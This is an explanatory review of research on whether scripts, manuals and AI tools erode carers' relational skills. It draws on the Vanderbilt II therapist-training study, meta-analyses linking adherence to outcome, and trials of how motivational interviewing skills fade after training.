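# Does Automating Emotional Support Erode Human Caregiving Skills? The Evidence

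## What counts as caregiving skill, and four ways automation could erode it

Emotional support means listening to, comforting and responding to a person in distress so that they feel understood. Nurses, care workers and counsellors give it as part of their jobs, and friends and relatives give it unpaid. Over the past half-century, health services, employers and software companies have shifted parts of this work from the carer's judgement to treatment manuals, scripts and triage software. More recently, they have also used AI to draft replies for crisis counsellors or talk directly to the person in distress. There has been much argument about whether carers lose the ability to do the work well as a result, but little measurement.

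Caregiving skill here means relational skill, the learned ability to give emotional support and build trust, as seen in what a person says and does. Warmth may be partly temperament, but people learn when to stay silent and how to ask plainly about suicide, and they could presumably lose those abilities. *Upskilling, reskilling and deskilling when using welfare technologies* (Frennert and Skagert, 2026), a study of Swedish elder care, treats relational care as skilled work and uses the political theorist Joan Tronto's list of what good care involves. The carer notices what the person needs, takes responsibility for it, has the competence to respond, and then watches how the person reacts and adjusts, so saying something soothing is only a small part of good care. Tronto's fifth element, "caring with", concerns how organisations and societies arrange care.

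The tools that do some of this work differ in how much they leave to the carer. A protocol is a written procedure that sets the steps of care, and a script also sets the words. Adherence is how closely a worker follows a protocol or treatment manual. A therapist can adhere perfectly and still leave the client feeling unheard. A copilot is an AI tool that drafts replies during a live conversation for a human to send, edit or reject. An AI coach comments on what a person has said and leaves the next reply to them.

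### Skill, performance and capacity

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with help from a protocol, software or AI. Unassisted skill is how well the same person does it without that help. Only unassisted skill can reveal erosion, but it is harder to observe because someone has to take the tool away.

Suppose raters score two counsellors' conversations out of 100. One counsellor gets a copilot for a year and the other continues without one.

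| | Before the tool | While one has the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellor with the tool | 50 | 62 | 45 |
| Colleague without it | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The tool's benefit is the 12-point gap between the two counsellors in the middle column, and the erosion is the 5-point gap in the last column. The 17-point drop from 62 to 45 overstates the erosion because 12 of those points came from the tool. The comparison with the colleague is needed because the fall from 50 to 45 might otherwise reflect harder callers or a stricter rater. If the colleague had also slipped to 45, there would be no reason to attribute the decline to the tool. If the colleague had instead climbed to 55 while the tool user came back to exactly 50, the tool would have prevented 5 points of learning without any visible decline.

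The tool may still have been worth using, since for a year callers got support that scored 62 instead of 50. The drawback appears when the counsellor has to work without it, such as when the software is down or when they have to talk to someone in a corridor.

Points on a made-up scale are hard to interpret without knowing how much people vary, so researchers usually convert them into an effect size, d. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores above were averages for two groups of counsellors, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 10, the benefit would be d = 1.2 and the erosion d = 0.5. *Definition and Criteria for the Assessment of Expertise in Psychotherapy* cites an early analysis of 475 studies by Smith, Glass and Miller,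 which found an effect of 0.85 for psychotherapy compared with no treatment. An effect of that size places the average treated person above roughly 80% of untreated people.

Human capacity, as distinct from skill, is the number of skilled people an organisation or community can call on. If a helpline goes from thirty counsellors to ten, and all ten still score 50, it has lost two-thirds of its capacity although nobody's skill has eroded. Deskilling is the loss of skill in a person or an occupation because of a change in how the work is organised or equipped. Skill decay is a narrower term for the fading of a learned skill when a person does not practise it or nobody corrects them.

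### Four routes to erosion

Four mechanisms could lower those scores or reduce the number of people who have the skill. All four rest on arguments, some by analogy with industry and some from ethics, and none of the works that describe them measured anyone's relational skill.

The most familiar of the four ways is loss of practice. The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which concerns process plants and flight decks. When designers automate the routine parts of a job, the operator is left to handle emergencies with skills that have faded from disuse. On this account, people learn how a process behaves only by operating it and seeing what happens, and they recall that knowledge easily only if they use it often. Bainbridge also reported a concern that former manual operators were supervising the new plants using skills that later generations would never acquire.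 For a helpline where software takes the ordinary calls and passes on the dangerous ones, the argument implies that counsellors get the hardest conversations with the least preparation, and that recruits have no easy calls to learn on. The analogy is imperfect because a plant operator has nowhere else to practise, whereas a counsellor also listens to people at home and over lunch, so disuse may do less damage to listening than to process control.

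Philosophers and nursing scholars have since made a moral version of the same case. In *Carebots and caregivers*, Vallor (2011) concluded that robots that care for people could deprive human carers of moral goods that come from caring or, in other settings, help to sustain them. By 2015 Vallor had widened this into an account of "moral deskilling", in which people who hand over occasions for moral judgement stop developing the capacity for it, though Vallor held that technology could also build moral skill. In *Cared for But Not Cared About?*, Kimani (2026) applied the idea to nursing as "relational deskilling", in which nurses remain answerable for whether care is adequate while AI leaves them fewer chances to exercise the judgement this requires. Kimani's paper is a conceptual analysis without data, so it gives a reason to look for erosion but doesn't estimate its size.

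Automation can also shift a carer's attention from the person to a procedure, such as a checklist, an alarm or a record that must be completed before the next visit, even if the carer has as many conversations as ever. Frennert and Skagert define deskilling as working conditions in which technology pushes attentiveness, responsibility and responsiveness into the background. They use "upskilling" for cases where technology expands workers' competence, control and judgement, and "reskilling" for cases where it shifts workers into new roles such as coordination and troubleshooting. Their definition of deskilling is broader than the test in the table. A care worker distracted by alarms all day gives worse care, but might give excellent care tomorrow if the alarms stopped. The worker has lost unassisted skill only if the habit of inattention continues without the alarms.

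Skill can also erode through replacement, in which an employer swaps trained staff for less trained staff or for software. This argument goes back to Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), a Marxist history of twentieth-century work by a former metalworker. One of its examples is the Ford Motor Company, where in 1903 all-round mechanics assembled each car in one spot. In January 1914 Ford started a moving conveyor for final assembly, and within three months assembling a car took a tenth of the time it once had. Each man now repeated one small operation for a flat wage. Turnover reached 380% in 1913. The workers who left still knew how to build a car, but the factory no longer needed that skill. Readers often reduce Braverman's argument to the claim that capitalism steadily simplifies all work, which Braverman considered too simple, according to Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry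 Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025).

Replacement is mainly a loss of capacity, which may be the greater danger. In *Tools of war and virtue*, a critique of Vallor, Hovd (2023) argued that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stunting individuals' moral development.

The last mechanism is the hardest to detect, because if people come to accept less as care, nobody will miss the skill that used to provide the rest. Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney warn in *AI companies are adopting 'care language'* (2026) that once people accept that technology can "care", they quietly begin to expect less of care. Kimani gives the example of an anxious student who talks to a university's chatbot at midnight, feels heard and falls asleep. The comfort is real, but nobody has judged how serious the distress is or taken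 responsibility for what happens next. If the university records the conversation as adequate support, it has less reason to employ or train someone who would have done both, and satisfaction scores could hold steady while this happens.

The same technology could also improve caregiving. Carers seldom learn how the other person experienced a conversation, and an AI coach could give them that feedback after every one. Exhausted counsellors listen badly however skilled they are, so software that takes over their notes might improve care by relieving overload. It might also free time to spend with patients, as many nurses hope. *Nurses’ Attitudes and Experiences With Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2026) brings together studies in which some nurses expected lighter paperwork to return them to the bedside, while others feared a loss of compassion and independent judgement. The nurses interviewed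 for *Navigating artificial intelligence in home healthcare* (2025) shared the hope of more time with patients, but so far they had found that digital systems added to their administrative work. For control rooms, Bainbridge proposed something more modest, that operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical.

### How researchers measure relational skill

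Telling these possibilities apart requires measuring relational skill, which is hard to do. The opinion paper *Deskilling dilemma* (2026) cites this difficulty as one reason there is so little systematic evidence on AI and deskilling in healthcare.

Ratings by trained observers come closest to measuring caregiving skill directly. Observers listen to recorded sessions, or watch the helper with a simulated patient (an actor or AI that plays a person in distress so that helpers can practise), and score the helper on a written scale. In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, therapists did standardised role-plays and averaged 40.5 on a standard competence scale. Twenty-two of them, about three-quarters, reached the pass mark of 36. Role-plays make scores comparable because every therapist faces the same client, but therapists may perform differently for an examiner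 than for their tenth client of the day. Observation is also slow and expensive, which keeps samples small, and a scale built for one kind of therapy may miss other kinds of good listening.

AI raters remove most of the cost of scoring, since software can score every conversation a helpline holds. However, a rater that learns from human scores copies the human raters' blind spots, and one that reads transcripts misses tone of voice and pauses. Scoring can also be circular when one language model marks replies that a similar model drafted.

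Clients' ratings have an authority that observers' ratings lack, because the skill exists for the client's sake. But people may not be rating the skill itself. Kimani discusses the many comparisons in which raters scored chatbot messages higher for empathy than clinicians' messages, usually on a five-point scale, and observes that these scores describe the message, not anyone's attention to the patient. Clients' recovery is a more robust measure but a less direct one, because it also depends on the illness, money and family.

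Self-report is easy to collect but the least trustworthy of the four. In a 20-year survey of over 4,000 therapists, most felt they were developing professionally throughout their careers. Yet earlier research reviewed by Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (2016) found that therapists tend to overestimate how effective they are and to overlook clients who are getting worse.

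### Whether therapists improve with experience

The colleague in the invented example stayed at 50, which may seem pessimistic because one would expect a counsellor working alone to improve.

Goldberg and colleagues tested that expectation on 18 years of records from a counselling centre at a large US university, covering 170 therapists and 6,591 patients. The average therapist appeared in the records for under five years. Before each session, patients filled in a 45-item questionnaire on symptoms, relationships and daily functioning, and the researchers measured outcomes as the change between a patient's first and last questionnaire. Patients improved substantially, by d = 0.94 on average, but the improvement shrank by 0.012 with each year of a therapist's experience, equivalent to one fewer successful outcome in every 148 patients. This tiny decline remained after adjustment for how ill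 the patients were, how long treatment lasted and how many patients the therapist was seeing. Even so, 67 of the 170 therapists had results that improved over time, and experienced therapists were slightly better at keeping patients beyond the second session.

Later work points more to stable outcomes than to a decline as therapists gain experience. Germer and colleagues repeated Goldberg and colleagues' analysis on German data in 2022 and found largely no association between experience and outcome. *A secondary analysis investigating therapist-effects in a guided internet-based intervention* (2026) reports that, in guided online therapy for depression, the link was close to zero in one trial and outcomes declined slightly with experience in another. In the role-play study above, observers did not give higher scores to therapists with more years of practice. The correlation was weakly negative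 and could be due to chance.

Patient outcomes are an imprecise measure of a therapist's skill, though. In the American data, differences between therapists accounted for only about 1% of the variation in patient improvement. On those figures, a therapist one standard deviation better than average would add about 0.11 to a patient's improvement, while chance alone would typically move the average for a caseload of 39, the study's mean, by about 0.18. A therapist could therefore lose a fair amount of skill without a detectable change in patients' questionnaire scores.

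The flat line may also reflect the kind of practice therapists get. The American therapists could see each patient's scores during treatment but were free to ignore them. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that the quality of experience matters more than its quantity, and that therapists rarely get the focused correction and repetition through which people improve at other difficult things. A study of trainees by Zumbul and Kivlighan (2026) offers partial support. Chow, a psychologist who writes about therapist training, describes its sample as 45 trainees who saw 192 clients under weekly supervision, with supervisors reviewing recordings of their sessions. Clients' distress fell as trainees' hours of experience grew (d = 0.31). However, the gain did not carry over from earlier clients to later ones, so it is unclear how much of it came from trainees getting better and how much from clients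 recovering as therapy went on. The study had no comparison group with lighter supervision.

These results weaken the assumption that a carer without the tool would have kept improving. They also suggest that using AI to give carers feedback is more promising than giving them extra hours of unobserved work. But automation could still erode skills by reducing practice. The therapists in these studies were all still seeing clients, and regular practice may maintain a skill without improving it.

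## The Vanderbilt II study of therapists trained to follow a manual

Psychotherapy was one of the first kinds of emotional support to have written protocols. To compare two therapies, researchers needed every therapist in a trial to give the same treatment, so they wrote manuals that set out what a therapist should look for and do, though usually not the exact words to say. Vanderbilt II, a five-year project at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, trained experienced therapists to follow such a manual. Independent raters scored how the therapists treated their patients before and after the training. It is one of the few studies to directly measure how therapists relate to patients while following a protocol.

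The therapists in this study still talked with patients themselves while following the manual, so they never lost practice. If the manual did harm, it was probably by drawing their attention away from the patient and towards the procedure.

The treatment was time-limited dynamic psychotherapy (TLDP), a talking therapy of up to 25 sessions. The therapist looks for a self-defeating pattern in the patient's relationships and points it out when it appears between them. For example, someone who expects rejection may be so guarded that other people withdraw, and may then be just as guarded with the therapist. TLDP was partly meant to help therapists work with patients whose attitudes strained the relationship, so training that made therapists harsher would have defeated that purpose.

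### The design and the measures

*Effects of Training in Time-Limited Dynamic Psychotherapy* (Henry, Strupp and colleagues, 1993) reported the average changes in the therapists. A second paper with the same main title (Henry, Schacht and colleagues, 1993) looked at which therapists changed and why.

The sixteen therapists were eight psychologists and eight psychiatrists in private practice, with an average of 5.6 years of experience. Each treated two patients in their usual way, trained for about a year while treating a third under supervision, and then treated two more with TLDP, for a total of 80 cases. Each therapist's earlier work served as the comparison for their later work. The patients had answered advertisements for low-cost therapy, and all had difficulties in their relationships. Both before and after training, each therapist received one patient who scored above the median for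 ability to use this kind of therapy and one who scored below it. The average score was the same in both periods, so easier or harder patients are unlikely to explain the results.

Training took two hours a week in groups of four. Two trainers, who had written the manual together, taught two groups each. The therapists began with lectures, reading and taped examples, and then each brought recordings of their own training case for discussion.

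Raters who did not know whether a session came from before or after training scored the third session of each case. They used a rating scale with one part for adherence to the TLDP manual and another for interviewing style, meaning the general quality of the therapist's technique apart from the manual. They also used a coding scheme, the Structural Analysis of Social Behavior, to record moment by moment how each person treated the other, from friendly to hostile and from controlling to leaving them free. Some remarks carry conflicting meanings. For example, a therapist who says "Take all the time you need, we have four minutes" offers freedom and withdraws it. The researchers called these contradictory messages "complex communications."

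The team had reasons to worry about these remarks. Henry, Schacht and Strupp (1990), in *Patient and Therapist Introject, Interpersonal Process, and Differential Psychotherapy Outcome*, had found that patients blamed themselves more often when their therapists made more statements that were subtly hostile and controlling. *Training Implications of Harmful Effects of Psychological Treatments* (Castonguay, Boswell and colleagues, 2010), a review of how therapy can go wrong, reports that therapists in poor-outcome cases belittled, blamed or ignored their patients more, and sent more contradictory messages, than therapists in good-outcome cases. These are correlations, and therapists may find it harder to be kind to patients who are hard to help.

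### What changed after training

The therapists learned much of what the manual taught. The last column of the table gives each change as an effect size, based on the spread of all sixteen therapists' scores before training.

| Score | Before | After | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence, all therapists | 113.2 | 153.0 | 1.85 |
| Adherence, Trainer A's groups | 112.9 | 181.2 | 3.18 |
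| Adherence, Trainer B's groups | 113.4 | 124.8 | 0.53 |
| Interviewing style, all therapists | 296.0 | 333.5 | 0.72 |
| Interviewing style, Trainer A's groups | 280.0 | 342.2 | 1.20 |
| Interviewing style, Trainer B's groups | 312.1 | 324.9 | 0.25 |

The therapists improved in several skills that are relational by most definitions. They paid more attention to feelings that came up in the session, talked more about their relationship with the patient, and asked more open-ended questions. But the moment-by-moment coding also showed more negative exchanges with patients and more contradictory messages. Henry and colleagues concluded that dictating particular behaviours to therapists may change other parts of therapy in unexpected and even counterproductive ways.

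The size of the deterioration depends on how it is measured. The therapists were more active after training, and the number of contradictory messages rose substantially, but their share of all communications did not. A therapist who makes twice as many remarks, with the same proportion of them contradictory, has not become less skilled. Henry and colleagues thought the raw number still mattered because their earlier research suggested that even a few such messages can do damage. That is a fair point about the patient's experience, but the raw number is weaker evidence that the therapists had lost an ability.

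### Why some therapists changed more than others

The averages conceal a large gap between the two trainers. Adherence rose six times as much in Trainer A's groups as in Trainer B's, although both men taught from the same manual and followed the same curriculum. (The gap in interviewing style looks large too, but with so few therapists it could be due to chance.)

To find out why, a senior member of the team listened to 40 hours of recorded training. Trainer A gave the therapists specific things to listen for, stopped the tape to ask questions such as "What were you thinking when you asked that?", and told them exactly which of their remarks had been good. He treated them as beginners in TLDP, however senior they were. Trainer B treated his therapists as fellow experts, let them raise their own questions and praised them in general terms. Both trainers agreed with this description of their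 teaching. It fits the suspicion, from the studies of therapists' experience, that people improve through focused correction. But with only two trainers, the effect of the teaching method can't be separated from the effect of other differences between the two men.

The therapists' temperaments also made a difference. They had filled in a questionnaire about how they treat themselves at their best and at their worst. At their best, all sixteen were friendly to themselves. At their worst, seven still were, while five rejected or neglected themselves and four blamed and oppressed themselves. The average count of contradictory messages rose by 8.8 among the self-neglecting therapists and by 9.3 among the self-blaming ones, but fell by 0.9 among those who stayed friendly to themselves. The share of contradictory messages rose by 5 and 8 percentage points in the two self-hostile groups and fell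 by 5 points in the third. Across all sixteen therapists, these changes average out to a rise of only about one point, which is why the share looked flat overall.

Adherence to the manual does not adequately explain why some of these therapists became colder. The four self-blaming therapists followed it most closely, but the self-neglecting therapists gained less in adherence than the average therapist, and their contradictory messages rose almost as much as the self-blaming group's. The seven friendlier therapists gained about as little in adherence, and their contradictory messages did not rise at all. When Henry and colleagues adjusted for adherence, the difference between the groups remained significant in three of four analyses. The strain of retraining, which may weigh most on people who are already hard on themselves, seems at least as good an explanation as the content of the manual.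 However, the groups are tiny, and one unusual therapist among four could change an average substantially.

### Other explanations for the deterioration

The study had no comparison group of therapists who didn't receive the training, so its therapists might have become more talkative or more brusque over the same period even without it. A large drift of that kind is unlikely, because therapists' results in the American counselling-centre records barely changed over many years, but those records measured patients' symptoms, not therapists' manners.

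Another weakness is that the ratings came from single sessions. The third session comes early, when a therapist using an unfamiliar method is likely to be most awkward, and each therapist contributed only two such sessions before training and two after. The treatment itself may also account for some of the friction. TLDP asks therapist and patient to discuss what is going on between them, which is a delicate subject. A therapist who raises it will probably have some tenser exchanges than an equally skilled one who avoids it.

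Vanderbilt II is evidence that a protocol can worsen some relational behaviour while people are learning it. Its most important gap on the question of erosion is that raters heard the trained therapists only while they were using the manual. The study had no later stage in which the therapists went back to their usual methods, so it has figures for the first two columns of the table in the invented helpline example but not the third. It therefore cannot show whether the harsher manner lasted or whether the therapists' unassisted skill suffered.

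### What happened to the patients

Bein, Anderson and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Training in Time-Limited Dynamic Psychotherapy*, compared the 32 patients whom the therapists treated before training with the 32 they treated afterwards. They expected better results after training, especially for patients whom clinicians usually consider poor candidates for brief therapy, but neither prediction held at the end of treatment. A year later, the patients treated after training did better on a measure of how dependent they were on other people, but the less suitable patients still showed no extra benefit.

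The year of training produced little measurable benefit and no measurable harm, but the study was too small to rule out harm. By a standard calculation, comparing 32 patients with 32 others gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about d = 0.7 or larger, which is close to the whole benefit of psychotherapy over no treatment.

Bein and colleagues also reviewed the 32 cases from after the training and judged that most of the therapists had not reached basic competence in TLDP, even though their adherence to the manual had risen by nearly two standard deviations. The study therefore provides limited evidence about therapists who have mastered a manual, because most of these therapists were still learning, when a new technique takes up attention that would otherwise go to the patient.

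### Whether closer adherence helps patients

If manuals work because therapists follow them, the patients of the most adherent therapists should improve the most. Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, pooled 36 studies that had tested this. The average correlation with outcome was 0.02 for adherence, from 32 findings, and 0.07 for competence, from 17. Neither was significantly different from zero. Adherence therefore accounted for about 0.04% of the variation in patients' outcomes. Owen and Hilsenroth (2014), in *Treatment Adherence*, mistakenly give 0.07 as the correlation for adherence.

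Power, Noble and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with 62 studies in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* and again found no significant link between adherence and outcome. Competence correlated with outcome (0.17), but only in studies whose analysis ignored which patients shared a therapist. Some of that link may therefore reflect therapists who are good at most things, including their relationships with patients. In therapy for children, Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019) found a small positive link between adherence and outcome (0.096) in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship between adherence, competence and outcome*.

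An average near zero can hide effects that cancel out, and the results in Webb and colleagues' review did vary more than chance would explain. At least two distortions probably affect the results, in opposite directions. Psychiatric Times' *Follow Your Patient Not a Manual*, a commentary hostile to manuals, argues that easy-going patients let the therapist stick to the manual and would have done well anyway, which makes adherence look more useful than it is. Castonguay and colleagues describe the reverse in cognitive therapy, where adherence went up because the therapy was going badly. When patients balked at the method, therapists often insisted on it more, and the patients became more reluctant. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the relationship, the link between the prescribed techniques and poor outcome was no longer significant.

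Therapists call that relationship the alliance, meaning the bond between therapist and patient and their collaboration on the work. Across different schools of therapy, it predicts outcome more consistently than adherence to a manual does. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) draws on 295 studies of the alliance with more than 30,000 patients. But Castonguay and colleagues cautioned in 2010 that nobody had firmly established that a good alliance causes improvement. Patients may warm to their therapists because they are already getting better.

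The cognitive therapy finding is the most useful part of this research for anyone who designs scripts or software for carers. A protocol probably does the most damage when the person in distress resists it and the carer responds with more of it. Managers would find average adherence scores easiest to monitor, but that carer can get the same score as one who followed the same steps with a willing patient.

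### The defence of manuals and the case for flexibility

Manuals have advantages that Vanderbilt II did not test. Wilson argued in *Manual-based treatments* that manuals bring evidence-based treatments into ordinary clinics, keep therapy focused, and help with training and supervision. They may also protect patients from the worst therapists. In *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression*, results varied more between therapists in psychodynamic therapy than in a more standardised treatment. The paper suggests that structure may hold back the best therapists while making results more consistent, so a health service may have to choose between reliably decent care and a mixture of excellent and ineffective care.

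On average, manuals seem to make little difference to patients' recovery. The Beck Institute's *Why Cognitive Behavior Therapy Clinicians Should Not Use Treatment Manuals* bases its case partly on *To manualize, or not to manualize* (Truijens, Zühlke-van Hulzen and Vanheule, 2018), which reviewed six direct comparisons and eight meta-analyses and did not find manual-based treatment superior. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* cites another meta-analysis that found no significant difference between therapy with and without a manual, and uses this to support improvisation. The finding also counts against the claim that manuals routinely damage therapists' ability to relate to people, because if they did, patients treated with manuals should have done worse.

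Therapists who have used manuals tend to like them. *What clinicians think of manualized psychotherapy interventions*, a review of studies of clinicians' opinions, found that they considered manuals compatible with flexibility and a good therapeutic relationship. These opinions don't measure skill or outcomes.

Owen and Hilsenroth offer better evidence that flexible use helps. They studied 70 clients of 28 doctoral students who worked from psychodynamic manuals at a university clinic. Raters scored how much of the prescribed technique the therapists used in the third session, the ninth and one near the end. Clients improved more when the amount of technique varied across their own treatment. This variation accounted for about 10% of the differences in outcome, after controlling for the alliance and differences between therapists. The natural interpretation is that good therapists adjust to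 the client. But therapists may also use less of the technique because the client is already improving, and an observational study cannot rule that out.

Some newer treatments give the therapist a set of strategies to choose from and order differently for each patient. Training can also teach relationship skills directly. Castonguay and colleagues describe a pilot in which five trainees learned a 16-session therapy for building the alliance. Their clients rated the alliance higher after the training, by a moderate to large margin, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. In another study they cite, doctoral students who received structured training in rapport and empathy had better early alliances with clients than students who received the usual supervision.

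The Vanderbilt team drew a similar lesson from its own results. In its grant record at the US National Institutes of Health (1990), the team described the study's manual as "first-generation" and proposed searching the videotapes for moments that repeatedly gave therapists trouble and building a new training programme around them.

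## How counselling skill fades after training in motivational interviewing

Unlike the Vanderbilt team, researchers who teach motivational interviewing have often scored their trainees before a course, right after it and again months later. Their results are among the few direct measurements of how relational skills fade.

Motivational interviewing is a way of counselling people who have mixed feelings about a change, such as drinking less. The counsellor listens closely, asks open questions and draws out the person's own reasons for the change instead of arguing for it, and gives advice only with permission. It is narrower than emotional support because it aims to change behaviour, and someone who does it well might still struggle to comfort a grieving widow. But both rely on the ability to understand what a person means and to show them that they have been understood.

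### How raters score a conversation

A rater listens to about 20 minutes of a recorded session, gives overall marks for qualities such as empathy, and sorts the counsellor's remarks into types. Suppose a man says that his wife nags him about drinking and has no idea what his days are like. "How much do you drink?" is a closed question, because it has a specific answer. "She keeps bringing it up" is a simple reflection, which restates what he said. "You wish she could see the pressure you're under" is a complex reflection, which adds something he implied but didn't say. Giving him advice without his permission counts against the counsellor.

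On one widely used scale, "beginning proficiency" requires, among other things, at least one reflection for every question, with half of the questions open and 40% of the reflections complex. Experts set these thresholds by judgement, and Forsberg, Forsberg and colleagues (2010) cautioned in *Clinician acquisition and retention of Motivational Interviewing skills* that the thresholds still needed testing.

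Of the 28 studies of therapist training in the review *Effectiveness of training methods for delivery of evidence-based psychotherapies*, 11 relied only on knowledge tests or trainees' self-reports, without directly measuring skill.

### What trainees lose in six months

*Sustaining motivational interviewing* (Schwalbe, Oh and Zweben, 2014) pooled 21 studies with 987 trainees who were already working, mostly in addiction treatment. Raters scored recordings of their interviews. Training was usually a two-day workshop of 12 to 15 hours. Immediately afterwards, trainees' skill was higher by d = 0.76, close to a large effect.

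Some trainees then got no further help, while others received feedback on recordings of their sessions, talked through their work with a coach, or both. The table's last two columns show the change since the end of the workshop, in standard deviations, with the number of groups for each figure in brackets.

| | Gain at the workshop | Change by 3 months | Change by 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop only | 0.76 (11) | −0.35 (5) | −0.30 (4) |
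| Workshop, then feedback or coaching | 0.75 (12) | 0.04 (8) | 0.03 (13) |

On these figures, trainees without further help lost between two-fifths and half of their gain within three months, while those with feedback or coaching kept theirs. The workshop-only estimates rest on very few groups, and different studies contribute to each column, so the apparent recovery between three and six months is probably noise. The comparison between trainees with and without further help is also weaker than it looks, because Schwalbe and colleagues compared trainees with their own earlier scores, and employers who pay for coaching may differ in other ways from those who don't.

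### The New Mexico trial

Miller, Yahne and colleagues (2004) addressed that last problem in *A Randomized Trial of Methods to Help Clinicians Learn Motivational Interviewing*. They recruited 140 licensed professionals who treated people for addiction and had counselled for about 15 years on average. Four groups took the same two-day workshop. Afterwards, one received no further support for eight months, one received written feedback on its recordings, one had up to six half-hour coaching calls, and one had both feedback and coaching. A fifth group started with only the manual and training videos and took the workshop later.

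The table shows the average rating for the "spirit" of motivational interviewing, an overall mark from 1 to 7. Clinical trials of the method have required a 5.

| Group | Before | Day after workshop | Four months later | Recordings at four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop only | 3.29 | 4.57 | 4.14 | 14 |
| Workshop and feedback | 3.82 | 5.00 | 5.13 | 23 |
| Workshop and coaching | 3.79 | 4.76 | 5.04 | 28 |
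| Workshop, feedback and coaching | 3.65 | 5.04 | 5.44 | 18 |
| Manual and videos | 3.65 | – | 4.13 | 23 |

The workshop-only clinicians fell to the level of colleagues who had only the manual and videos, while the three groups with extra help improved slightly. The workshop-only group still scored 0.85 above its own starting point, so Miller and colleagues overstated the loss when they wrote that its gains had returned to baseline.

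Part of the fall in scores may come from a change in the test. The day after the workshop, the clinicians interviewed actors, and four months later they sent in recordings of real clients. Clinicians tend to score higher in role-plays, so skill could appear to fade in every group. But the change can't explain why the workshop-only group did worse than the others, because all four groups were tested the same way.

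The small number of recordings is a bigger problem. Only 14 of the 24 workshop-only clinicians sent one in at four months. When Miller and colleagues tested all six of their measures together, the four workshop groups did not differ significantly. By eight months the workshop-only group's rating was back up to 4.58 without further training, although only 12 clinicians were still sending recordings. The fifth group's rating fell from 4.91 to 4.18 in the four months after its delayed workshop, even though it received written feedback. It reached 5.15 only after the group also received coaching calls.

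The clinicians also chose which session to send, so the recordings show what they could do when they tried, and their everyday work may have been worse. The clinicians' opinions of their own skill were little help in judging it. Before training, those who agreed more strongly with the statement "I am a good listener" tended to use a smaller share of complex reflections.

At four months, only the clinicians who had received both feedback and coaching had clients who talked more about changing, and resisted less, than clients had before the training. Earlier research had linked that kind of talk to later changes in behaviour, but the trial did not follow the clients to see whether their behaviour changed.

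### Studies that don't fit the pattern

A larger Swedish trial found much less fading. Beckman, Forsberg and colleagues (2017), in *The dissemination of motivational interviewing in Swedish county councils*, randomly assigned 174 nurses, social workers and other staff to a workshop alone or to a workshop plus six half-hour supervision calls, one a month. In the workshop-only group, average empathy on a five-point scale rose from 2.67 to 3.30 and was 3.40 six months later. The group's average spirit rating rose from 2.36 to 3.08, then fell to 2.92. The supervised group did better on six of the seven measures at six months, mostly because it had kept improving.

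The Swedish researchers used actors at every stage, so a switch to real clients could not have lowered their later scores. That suggests some of the fading in other studies came from the way researchers measured it. In the workshop-only group, the share of trainees who reached the threshold for overall ratings still fell from 48% to 40%, while in the supervised group it rose from 52% to 61%.

Other features of the trial probably made retention look better than it would be in an ordinary workplace. Only 15% of invited staff took part, and they were probably keener than their colleagues. Before each follow-up recording, participants were told to use the skills they had learned. The raters also knew who had received supervision, and some had provided it.

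Forsberg and colleagues spent two and a half years following counsellors at Sweden's national quit-smoking helpline, who received 84 hours of group supervision during that time. Average scores rose on most measures, though individual counsellors' scores varied widely. The counsellors attributed their worse sessions to tiredness, personal troubles and difficult callers. Average empathy reached the proficiency threshold after about a year, and the average spirit rating reached it after almost two.

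The study covered only three counsellors, because the other six in the supervised group had too few recordings or had moved to other duties, and it had no unsupervised comparison group. The starting scores may be the most informative result. About a year and a half after a two-day workshop, all three counsellors were below the threshold on every measure that had one. They may have lost the skill or never properly acquired it, since nobody recorded them straight after the workshop.

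One skill declined even under supervision, as the counsellors went back to asking more closed questions in the last months of the study. The helpline's manual contained a list of closed questions about smoking habits, which may have kept their score for this skill down. A script can therefore lower a counsellor's listening scores without any loss of ability.

The results for Dutch diabetes nurses were the most discouraging. *Minimal improvement of nurses' motivational interviewing skills in routine diabetes care* (Jansink, Braspenning and colleagues, 2013) compared 30 nurses who received 16 hours of training over six months with 35 untrained nurses. About a year later, raters watched videos of the nurses' consultations without knowing who had been trained. The trained nurses had improved more than the untrained nurses on only two of 24 skills, by 0.39 and 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to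 4. With 24 comparisons, about one would pass the usual test of significance by chance.

These nurses had a help desk, quarterly phone calls and an optional extra session with feedback on a video, so a lack of follow-up cannot be the whole explanation. Again, there was no recording straight after the training, so we can't tell whether the skills faded or were never learned. Nurses used more of the skills in longer consultations. In a visit of 15 to 20 minutes they also had to measure glucose, blood pressure and weight, so some may have had the skills but too little time to use them.

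### Practice without correction

The clinicians in Miller and colleagues' study who received only a workshop went straight back to counselling clients, so they had plenty of practice but no feedback on how their conversations had gone. Miller and colleagues cite the psychologist Jay Ziskin, who compared ordinary clinical work to learning golf in dense fog, where the player feels the club hit the ball but never sees where it lands. This comparison fits the evidence that therapists' results barely change over years of experience.

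Feedback without enough practice may not work either. In *Barriers and Facilitators for Implementing Motivational Interviewing*, Norwegian social insurance caseworkers said the skill was hard to maintain despite monthly supervision, because they had nowhere to use it outside their motivational interviewing sessions. The study did not test whether more practice would have helped.

The kind of skill that faded also limits what these studies can predict. The New Mexico workshop mostly led clinicians to make fewer of the remarks that the method discourages, such as confronting the client, and not many more of those it recommends. The fading may therefore have been a return to old habits. A nurse who has listened well for twenty years has no such habits to return to, and her skill could last much longer than one learned in a two-day course.

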